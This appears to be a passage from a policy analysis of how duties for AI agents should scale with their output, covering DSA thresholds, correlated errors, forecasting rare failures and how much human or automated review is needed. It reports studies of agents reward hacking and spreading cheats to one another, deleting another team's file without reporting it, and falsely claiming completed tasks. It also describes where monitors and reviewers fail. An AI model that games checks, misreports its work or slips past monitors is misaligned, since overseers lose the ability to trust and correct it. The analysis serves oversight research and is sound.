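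A service could also realistically cut its user numbers to avoid obligations. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, feared that Category 1 would force it to verify the identity of volunteer editors. It said it could escape the category by cutting the number of British visitors by about three quarters, which would have protected nobody. The High Court dismissed the foundation's challenge to the regulations in August 2025, but warned that the ruling did not permit the authorities to seriously impede Wikipedia's work.

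Verfassungsblog quotes estimates of $150 million to €260 million a year for a single large platform to comply with the DSA. At the higher figure, a service near the threshold, with 46.6 million users, would pay about €5.60 per user, and one with 364 million would pay about 70 cents. The real gap is probably smaller, because the largest companies run more complex services and have more to assess. But some costs, such as a compliance department and a yearly audit, don't shrink in proportion to the number of users.

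Some features of the DSA reduce these problems, though services still have an incentive to stay just below 45 million users. The six-month average prevents one unusually busy month from triggering the duties, and a service has four months to prepare. A service loses its designation only after staying below 45 million for a full year, so it can't avoid the duties by briefly turning users away. The Commission ended the designation of the adult site Stripchat under this rule in May 2025.

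A more basic objection is that size can be a poor guide to danger, as the suicide forum shows. This objection would be decisive against a law that exempted small services from all duties, but it is weaker against the DSA and the British Act because both keep some duties for smaller services.

### What the extra duties have achieved

The benefits must be large to justify costs on this scale, and the clearest example of such a benefit so far is the TikTok Lite case. In April 2024 TikTok released this app in France and Spain with a programme that rewarded people for watching videos. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risk of addiction before such a release, but TikTok had not done so. The Commission opened proceedings, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days. In August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU, an outcome that no complaint about an individual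 video would have achieved.

Fines have taken longer. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, two years after opening its investigation. It found that X's blue checkmark misled people about whether X had verified an account, that X's archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. The rule against deceptive design applies to smaller platforms too, so only the archive and data access obligations depended on X's size. The fine didn't address whether X had done enough to reduce systemic risks.

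The Temu case is closer to the purpose of the threshold. In May 2026, two years after designating the shopping platform, the Commission fined it €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. For a service that grows as fast as ChatGPT, a two-year wait would leave many people exposed to a risk before the Commission imposed a penalty.

The audits and risk reports have produced a lot of information of mixed quality. A coalition of civil society groups complained in 2025 that the first risk reports included too little about platform design and too little data on whether safety measures worked. The auditors are legally independent, but the companies choose and pay them. Outside researchers could provide a further check, although PPC Land reports that six of the eight data applications Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025 were withdrawn.

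It is still hard to say whether the extra duties have made users safer. The Commission has designated only 28 services, and they differ so much from one another and from smaller services that a comparison would prove little. The evidence shows that regulators can obtain changes to a whole service that individual complaints could not, which is a good reason to keep some duties for large services, but it doesn't show that 45 million users is the right threshold.

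### People reached, not outputs

The DSA shows that one law can contain both individual rights and duties triggered by volume. A seller whose account is suspended can demand an explanation from a platform of any size, and a very large platform must examine the risks of its whole system in addition to giving such explanations.

But the number of people reached triggers the second duty. The DSA's count is a crude measure of exposure because it leaves out how much each person uses the service. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month counts the same as someone who talks to it for hours every day. Counting users suits risks to elections and public debate, which depend heavily on how many people a service can influence.

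The Digital Services Act's count of monthly users, like the AI Act's count of business users, is a poor measure of how much AI agents do. A service that gives 45 million people one answer each a month reaches the threshold with 540 million outputs a year. A retailer's agent that takes a billion actions a year on a million customers' accounts produces almost twice as many outputs, but reaches only about 2% of the threshold.

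## Whether harm from AI agents grows in proportion to their output

The number of actions an agent takes is a better guide to its harm than the number of users it has, but only if harm rises with the number of actions. If a hundred times as many actions cause a hundred times as much harm, the same duty on every output can work well, because liability grows with harm as long as victims can collect damages. If harm grows faster than output, a rule applied to each output separately will miss some of the harm. If harm grows much more slowly, a large deployment is only slightly more dangerous than a small one, which favours a single duty per deployment. The retailer example has so far assumed that harm is exactly proportional to output.

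### More of the same harm, or a new kind

McKenna and Hartzog distinguish between "scale is more", where effects of the same kind add up, and "scale is different", where new kinds of effects appear. They illustrate the second with vaccination. Once enough people are immune, a disease stops spreading, but a country that vaccinates 80% of the people required doesn't get 80% of that protection.

They describe four ways in which scale can change a problem:

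- It can affect other people. A company with enough personal data can find patterns and apply them to people whose data it never collected.
- It can create new problems. A few delivery robots on a pavement are annoying, but enough of them would change the character of a walkable neighbourhood.
- It can undermine old assumptions about costs and benefits. Software that copies millions of public web pages does more than a person who reads a few and takes notes, because it gathers information that was previously too scattered to use.
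- It can change which remedies work. A lawsuit over one false statement may help the victim, but lawsuits are a poor answer to misinformation that software produces automatically.

For most of the retailer's errors, harm grows roughly in proportion to their number. The 10,000th customer whose account the agent wrongly closes loses about as much as the first. The remedy may change, however, because one employee can easily reverse ten closures a year by hand but not 10,000.

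Harm can also build up from actions that seem harmless one at a time. Zale's *When Everything is Small* describes this in short-term rentals and ride-hailing. Regulators traditionally placed few demands on people who let out a room or gave someone a lift. Platforms such as Airbnb and Uber multiplied these small transactions until they had wider effects, including the loss of long-term rental housing. Inspecting a single booking would not have revealed that loss, and a rule that exempts small or harmless-looking AI outputs would miss cumulative harm in the same way.

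### Ohm's case for stricter rules on giants

Ohm (2018), in *Regulating at scale*, argues that most laws either treat all companies alike or assume that a company twice as large is only twice as harmful. A fixed penalty for each victim of wiretapping reflects the second approach. Ohm thinks the power and harm of some online companies grow much faster than their size, so a platform with a billion users is more than 100 times as dangerous as one with 10 million.

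Ohm gives three reasons, quoted by McKenna and Hartzog. People may feel a stronger duty to prevent a small harm to a million users out of a billion than the same harm to ten users out of 10,000. Online platforms spread into new countries without dealing with local regulators. Size also brings power, particularly in artificial intelligence.

The comparison of victims is a moral argument about how much a million victims should count. It doesn't show that harm outgrows size, since both platforms injure one user in 1,000 and the harm is therefore exactly proportional. The point about power is more relevant to AI agents. If a small shop locks a customer out, the customer can go elsewhere, but losing access to a dominant retailer may be much more harmful. The average loss L would then rise with the company's size, even if the agent made no more errors per action.

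### The same people shut out everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman describe how losses can also grow when many employers adopt the same system. As McKenna and Hartzog summarize the argument, one employer's arbitrary decision is usually not a serious moral wrong if it is unbiased, because other employers will be arbitrary in other ways. A shared system's arbitrary choices, though, can exclude the same people from a whole field of work.

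Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten companies, and each company wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the companies err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is one in 10 billion. If they all use the same system and it treats each applicant the same way every time, all ten companies reject the same 100 people.

Both cases involve 10,000 decisions and 1,000 errors, so N and p are the same. But the second case does much more harm, because it is worse for one person to lose all ten opportunities than for ten people to lose one each. No company would notice the difference from its own records, because each would see an ordinary error rate of 10%. The developer could notice it by comparing results across its customers.

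In practice, companies set their own criteria and don't all buy from the same developer, so the overlap will usually be smaller. A regulator could measure it by checking how often several companies using the same system decide against the same person.

### Errors that happen together

Identical systems also make the yearly number of errors harder to predict. The retailer with 10 million actions expects 100 harmful ones a year. If errors are independent, the actual number typically differs from 100 by about 10 (the standard deviation).

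Now suppose that errors are slightly correlated, so that one harmful action makes others a little more likely. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of two parts. Each action contributes p × (1 − p), and there are N of them. Each ordered pair of actions contributes r × p × (1 − p), where r is the correlation between the two, and there are N × (N − 1) such pairs. Together they give

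variance = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Suppose r is 1 in 100,000, an illustrative figure. If one action turns out to be harmful, the chance that any other given action is harmful then rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 2 in 100,000. Nobody could detect such a small change by looking at two actions, but 10 million actions form so many pairs that the final bracket in the formula equals about 101, and the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 100.

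| Actions a year | Expected harmful actions | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, r = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10 million | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

The correlation would hardly affect the smallest retailer. The largest retailer loses the main advantage of high volume, which is that independent errors average out, so its typical forecasting error is now as large as the forecast itself.

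One bad software release in a decade would be enough to produce this correlation. Suppose the retailer with 10 million actions has about 67 harmful ones in each of nine years and 400 in the tenth, when a faulty update is in use. The average is still 100 a year, but the standard deviation is about 100.

Even without a faulty update, copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, because they share their training and usually their instructions. If a sale prompts thousands of customers to make a request that the agent misreads, its copies could repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

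Correlation can raise the average harm, even though the average number of errors remains N × p, if each error causes a larger loss when many arrive at once. Suppose the retailer's staff can quickly restore 150 accounts a year, and any further customers have to wait and lose $10,000 each instead of $2,000. With independent errors, the retailer would almost never reach 150. With the faulty update, 250 customers would have to wait in the tenth year, adding $2 million in losses. Averaged over the decade, that is $200,000 a year, which doubles the total expected harm.

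A cautious company could release each update to a small share of its agents first. If 5% of actions used a faulty version while the company looked for problems, most customers would never encounter it.

### Predicting rare failures from small tests

Harm can also seem to grow faster than output because tests before release were too small to reveal it. Suppose one request in 100,000 makes the agent do something harmful half the time, and all other requests are safe. A test with 1,000 requests has only a 1% chance of including a dangerous one, so the developer will probably see no harm. In a year with 10 million requests, about 100 will be dangerous and about 50 will cause harm. The problem will seem to the developer to have appeared as use grew, even though the rate of harm was 1 in 200,000 all along.

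In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such failures from tests in which none occurs. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. The method also uses near misses, unlike the rule of three from drug trials. For each test request, the researchers estimate how likely the model is to produce the unwanted behaviour, for instance by asking for many replies and counting the bad ones. A request that got a safe reply the first time may get a dangerous one every few hundred tries.

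The researchers then rank the requests by this probability, q, and study how the highest values grow as the number of requests, n, increases. They convert each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log q)

For the riskiest requests, statistical theory suggests that the score should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

highest score among n requests ≈ c + d × log n

Researchers estimate c and d from the ten riskiest requests in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n. With 1,000 test requests, for example, they can estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 requests will be.

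Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to predict how likely the worst of 90,000 was to produce such instructions, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. It also made smaller errors than the simpler method when forecasting how likely models were to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

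The team also forecast the chance that at least one of n replies would be harmful. That chance can be high even if no single request is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. With 1,000 test requests, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

The method is useful for deciding which failures to investigate before release, but it is not precise enough to set a legal duty, because a factor of ten is the difference between 10 injured customers and 100. The study covered deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. To get from 1,000 test requests to 10 million actions, a developer would have to extend the line ten times further. The researchers expect the method to work at larger scales, but generating enough requests to check would have been too expensive. They also assumed that real requests resemble those in the test, which may be wrong if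 users find new tasks for an agent or try to misuse it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The error rate can change when agents see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests accepted only a wrong answer. Agents could be honest by submitting correct code that failed this test or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which their instructions explicitly forbade.

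Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then read the record still cheated. Cheating could also carry over to another task. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

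Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network had orders to cheat in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

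Having more agents did not by itself cause more cheating. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 did in teams of 256. Cheating became common when agents could see others do it. Volume is therefore a poor measure of the risk of cheating unless one also knows how many agents read the same records.

A simple model shows how such contact could make harm grow faster than output. Suppose that every agent at a company reads about each harmful action and has a 5% chance of repeating it. With ten agents, each original harmful action leads to 0.5 copies on average, those lead to 0.25 more, and so on, for a total of two harmful actions. With 16 agents, each harmful action leads to 0.8 copies, and the total is five. The 16 agents also commit 60% more original harmful actions, so the company suffers four times as much harm as it would with ten. With 20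 agents, each harmful action leads to one more on average, and in the model the copying never dies out. If the company split the 20 agents into two groups with separate records, the total would fall back to two per original harmful action.

These percentages come from situations designed to tempt the agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The results also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

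The same process appears to occur outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents that looked there for good techniques found fraudulent ones. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) also reports that unsafe practices passed from one agent to another during a two-week laboratory study.

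It is harder to know how much of the bad behaviour in real incidents comes from imitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board, and points out that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board may mainly have helped agents that were misbehaving anyway. Vaid's experiments are better evidence about imitation because Vaid chose what each agent saw.

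### The same volume with very different error rates

Even if each agent's harm is proportional to its output, the proportion may differ greatly between agents. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company tested each model in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

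OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, nearly 80 times as often. Models from the same company also varied widely. Gray Swan found a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, although Google released them within a week of each other.

If those rates held in ordinary use, an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat 628,000 times in a million tasks, and one based on GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat 400,000 times in 50 million. A law that applied only to agents performing more than 10 million tasks would cover the second agent and exempt the first, even though the first would cheat more times in total.

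The rates probably don't hold in ordinary use, because a test of cheating has to give agents a chance to cheat. They also vary with the setting. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Vaid's experiments, cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. Britain's AI Security Institute found much smaller differences when it tested several models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates that include 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

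A model's capability does not determine its error rate either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the Institute's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model. The company that uses the model can also change the rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that strict instructions against cheating cut the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased the rate for four of the models. A company that adds such instructions to its agent therefore needs to test their effect.

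The average loss varies as well. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from users' public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. Still, they suggest that a count of errors is a poor measure of losses without a record of how serious each error was.

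Volume still matters, because the largest retailer in the example takes 100,000 times as many actions as the smallest, a much bigger difference than the 80-fold range in Gray Swan's tests. Volume is therefore a reasonable way to tell very large deployments from very small ones, but a poor way to rank two companies of similar size. Close to a threshold, the error rate can easily matter more.

### Harm that grows more slowly than output

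As with drugs, wider use can also reveal a problem sooner, and a developer that corrects it early prevents most of the harm. Suppose a single fault causes all of the retailer's errors, every victim complains, and the developer starts work on a fix after the 20th complaint. The table shows how many customers are harmed in the first year, depending on how long the fix takes.

| Actions a year | No correction | Corrected in 30 days | Corrected in one day |
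|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 100 | 28 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 842 | 47 |

Volume rises 100-fold from the second retailer to the third, and without a correction, harm rises by the same factor. Harm rises 30-fold if the correction takes 30 days, and little more than doubles if it takes one day. The largest retailer reaches 20 complaints within a day, so nearly all of its remaining harm occurs while the developer is working on the correction. That is a strong reason to require large deployments to have a quick way to stop or restrict an agent.

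The smallest retailer would need 200 years to collect 20 complaints. Its customers benefit only if the developer learns of the fault from larger retailers and corrects it for everyone. In that case, growth at other retailers makes each of the small retailer's actions safer.

People outside the company may adapt too. McKenna and Hartzog observe that unusual behaviour can be especially harmful because nobody is prepared for it, and that people have more reason to develop protections once it becomes common. They discuss electric cars, which were dangerous to pedestrians who listened for engines, so regulators required the cars to make artificial noise. If every car were electric, people would probably stop relying on engine sounds. Similarly, once most shops use agents, banks and customers might routinely ask for confirmation before acting on an agent's message.

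Neither kind of improvement is certain. A developer can correct only the faults it finds, and agents do not reliably report their own errors. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described cheating as wrong less than half the time. In several cases documented by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. If a customer doesn't notice the error either, the 20th complaint may never come.

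People can also adapt by getting used to a harm. McKenna and Hartzog describe how constant exposure to surveillance leads people to take it for granted and stop thinking about it critically. Customers who come to expect mistakes from agents might likewise stop reporting small ones. If complaints levelled off while an agent's volume kept growing, the retailer would have to check some of the agent's actions itself to learn whether the harm had levelled off too.

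## How much checking a growing volume of agent actions needs

The number of actions a retailer must check depends on what the checks are for. The retailer may want to show that its agent rarely errs, to show that the harm it causes in a year stays below a limit, or to stop every harmful action before it takes effect.

### The goal decides the number of checks

Reviewers who want to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions cause harm have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen actions and find none that caused harm. This figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical rule used in drug trials. It is the same whether the agent takes 10 million actions a year or a billion. The smallest retailer, whose agent takes 10,000 actions a year, would need three years to collect 30,000.

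A limit on the number of harmful actions works differently. Suppose a year contains H harmful actions and the retailer checks a random share f of everything the agent does. Each harmful action escapes the sample with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them escape is (1 − f)^H. The retailer can rule out H or more harmful actions if that chance is only 5%:

(1 − f)^H = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 ÷ H when H is large

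To show that fewer than 100 actions were harmful, the retailer must check 3% of all actions and find no harmful ones. That is 300,000 checks for 10 million actions and 30 million for a billion. A stricter limit requires checking a larger share, about 26% for a limit of ten harmful actions and 95% for a limit of one.

People would have to check every action to stop all the harmful ones. At one minute each, checking 10 million actions would take about 167,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works roughly 1,800 hours a year, so the retailer would need about 93 reviewers. For a billion actions, it would need about 9,300.

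| Goal | 10,000 actions a year | 10 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 checks over three years | 30,000 checks (0.3 reviewers) | 30,000 checks (0.3 reviewers) |
| Show fewer than 100 harmful actions a year | 300 checks (5 hours) | 300,000 checks (3 reviewers) | 30 million checks (280 reviewers) |
| Stop every harmful action | 10,000 checks (0.1 reviewers) | 10 million checks (93 reviewers) | 1 billion checks (9,300 reviewers) |

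At $20 an hour, a one-minute check costs 33 cents, so the 30,000 checks cost $10,000. Even the retailer with 10 million actions can easily afford that.

An agent must be much safer than the limit requires to pass such a test reliably. The retailer's agent harms a customer once in 100,000 actions, which is ten times safer than a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, but 30,000 checks still have a 26% chance of including at least one harmful action. If they include exactly one, the retailer has to extend the sample to about 47,000 to reach the same conclusion. This agent can't reliably pass a test for the limit of 100 harmful actions a year, because it causes about 100 in 10 million actions and a 3% sample would probably find about three of them.

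Measuring the error rate takes more checks than showing that it is low. An estimate within about 20% of the true rate requires finding roughly 100 harmful actions. If 1 in 100,000 actions is harmful, that takes about 10 million checks, which is 1% of the largest retailer's actions but all of the middle one's.

These numbers hold only if the sample is random and reviewers recognise harm when they see it. A sample is not random if the agent's managers choose the cases, or if all the checks take place in January and a faulty update arrives in June. Since errors can come in clusters, reviewers should spread the checks over the year. If the developer replaces the model every month, each version needs its own 30,000 checks, or 360,000 a year. Ensuring that reviewers recognise harm is much harder than drawing a random sample.

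### What human reviewers miss

Companies still rely heavily on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

Anthropic, which wanted to replace such reviewers, ran the largest test of them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent. The agent asked permission before running commands, and at one point the experimenters replaced a request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

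If reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 220,000 checks, compared with 30,000 if they catch every one. At the same 13.6% catch rate, if the largest retailer hired 9,300 people to check everything, about 8,600 of the year's 10,000 harmful actions would still get through.

That catch rate may be too pessimistic. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes could not damage their own projects, and they were programming rather than reviewing full-time. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automated check does better. But ordinary users of the agent approve 97% of its permission requests while rejecting 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

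Spending more time on each check seems to help. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced faults the standard checks missed. They corrected 28 of 71 such faults, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. A programming task involves more than closing an account, but if each of 10 million actions took 10.8 minutes to check properly, the retailer would need about 1,000 reviewers instead of 93.

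Participants who missed the fault were also usually confident in their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. Many had run an example that already worked or asked the agent to check itself, and neither step was likely to expose the fault. A retailer therefore can't find out how good its reviewers are by asking them.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images. A majority vote among several students did slightly worse than one student alone, because a vote improves accuracy only if each voter is right more than half the time.

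Far fewer than 10% of the actions that the retailer's reviewers check would be harmful. A reviewer who checks one action a minute would see 108,000 a year, and only about one would be harmful.

Experience may also make reviewers less strict. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they think the drop in comments points more to habit than to better code.

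There is also some evidence that experienced users keep paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that they let the programming agent work without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have switched from reading every request to watching for signs of trouble, which is probably a better use of their time.

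Better displays have not solved the problem so far. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that sets out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study with 12 people, the screen helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. They were also more confident when they missed an error.

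More review can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires, not by running an experiment on people. Anthropic's catch rates show how this could happen. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, and the 50 riskiest account for 90% of the harm. A reviewer who sees only those 50 and catches 17% of the harmful ones prevents about 15% of the day's harm. A reviewer who sees all 500 in random order catches 17% of the harmful ones among the first 50 and 5% of those after that, which prevents about 6%.

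*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that employers test their reviewers by planting known errors among the agent's outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting anyone decide on an approval they would benefit from. Planted errors may help reviewers catch real ones, because Epping and colleagues found in a field experiment that people missed fewer cancerous cells when half of their practice images showed one than when a fifth did. But if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, employers will overestimate their reviewers.

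### Automated review

Fatigue doesn't affect automated checks. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had attempted a harmful action that went beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A retailer's check could make the same mistake by treating a customer's complaint about an account as a request to close it.

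The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At 10 million actions a year, it would raise about 40,000 false alarms and catch 83 of the 100 harmful actions, so only about one alarm in 480 would be real. An employee who had to review every alarm could easily start to dismiss them without looking.

Anthropic's check has two stages. A fast filter first examines every action not on a list of safe ones. It misses 6.6% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, which removes most false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. If the retailer with 10 million actions used only the filter, it would catch about ten more harmful actions a year than with both stages, and raise about 810,000 more false alarms. If an employee spent one minute on each alarm, each extra catch would cost about $26,000,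 while the average loss from a harmful action is $2,000.

In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), other monitors missed from below 10% to about 70% of misbehaviour, depending on the model. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms in its tests were false. The share of false alarms would be much higher at the retailer, because harmful actions are far rarer in ordinary customer service than unsafe behaviour was in the test data.

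Automated review is still much cheaper than human review. *AutoMonitor-Bench* mostly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes. At that price, a check that writes 200 tokens costs 0.2 cents, plus the cost of reading the record. If an employee spends a minute on each false alarm, that adds 0.13 cents per action. The total, about a third of a cent, is a hundredth of the cost of a human check. It is worth paying even if the software prevents only half of the two cents of harm expected from each action.

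A law that fixed the share of actions people must review would suit some agents poorly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If each review takes one minute, the difference over 10 million tasks amounts to the work of nine full-time employees.

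### Whether monitoring can keep up

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual methods of supervising employees will work for AI agents. Employers rarely observe everything their staff do, and watching agents that act at "superhuman speed and scale" will cost even more than watching staff. Some of the agents' work is also hard to judge, such as business decisions for an online shop. And a company that has people check everything loses much of the benefit of using an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents outpace their human reviewers, and warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

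Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors promising, but risky because they can fail in the same ways and may encourage people to trust the system too much. Kolt adds that monitoring finds problems but does not prevent or penalise them.

Cost is a convincing argument against checking every action by hand, but a weaker one against random sampling, because 30,000 checks are enough to put an upper limit on the error rate however fast the agent works. Whether a check prevents harm depends on when it takes place. Anthropic's software blocks an action before the agent carries it out, so it does prevent harm. Sampling doesn't help when the work is hard to judge, because a reviewer who can't tell a good pricing decision from a bad one can't estimate the error rate, even after checking 30,000 of them.

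Htin, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, sees a similar gap in negligence law. Htin applies the Hand formula to human oversight in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary for Harvard's law and technology journal, and argues that nobody has defined the formula's B, the burden of the precaution, for the person who supervises an AI system. If a hospital buys software because it finds tumours that doctors can't see, asking a doctor to verify each finding makes B effectively infinite. Courts may then reason backwards from the injury and assume that someone was careless.

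Htin would replace this vague burden with three duties. Companies that use AI would have to design work so that people can supervise the AI effectively, which includes training those people for failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and courts would presume negligence after an unexplained injury unless the developer had followed a recognised standard. Developers and the companies using their systems would both have to monitor the systems in use and report failures.

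For routine actions, B is easier to calculate than Htin suggests. A one-minute check costs 33 cents and the agent errs once in 100,000 actions, so reviewers who caught every error would cost about $33,000 per harmful action caught. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, they would cost about $245,000 per harmful action caught. Since the average loss is $2,000, no court applying the Hand formula should require the retailer to check every action by hand. Htin's point is stronger for the hospital, where the catch rate is unknown.

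*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that a human supervisor can't make up for a poor design, and that having one may shield the developer from liability. Tschider would move the legal duties to the people who design, test and govern the system. The evidence on reviewers supports that move for agents that take many actions, because a better test before release affects every action and doesn't depend on an employee noticing one error a year.

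### What to count

Any duty that grows with volume needs a definition of volume. The table compares six possible measures.

| Measure | Fit with harm | How a company could keep it low |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Poor, because one user may account for millions of actions | Sell to a few large customers |
| Tasks | Fair, but one task may take two steps or 2,000 | Combine many jobs into one task |
| Actions | Good if the actions are similar | Combine several steps into one command |
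| Tokens | Poor, because a long report may be harmless and a short command may delete a database | Use a model that writes less |
| Money moved | Good for financial loss, but blind to injury and defamation | Send payments through another firm |
| Irreversible actions | Good for severity, but someone has to judge what is irreversible | Describe actions as reversible |

A user threshold is the worst choice for agents. Suppose a company sells an AI agent to 20 insurers, and the agent takes 3 billion actions a year on their customers' policies. At the retailer's error rate, it would harm 30,000 people. Yet it would have only 20 business users, and the people it harmed might not count as users.

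Developers can count tool calls more easily than tasks. In a tool call, a model uses software to do something, such as send an email. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls. It could count the calls that customers' agents made but could not reliably group them into tasks. The company that runs the agent can count both.

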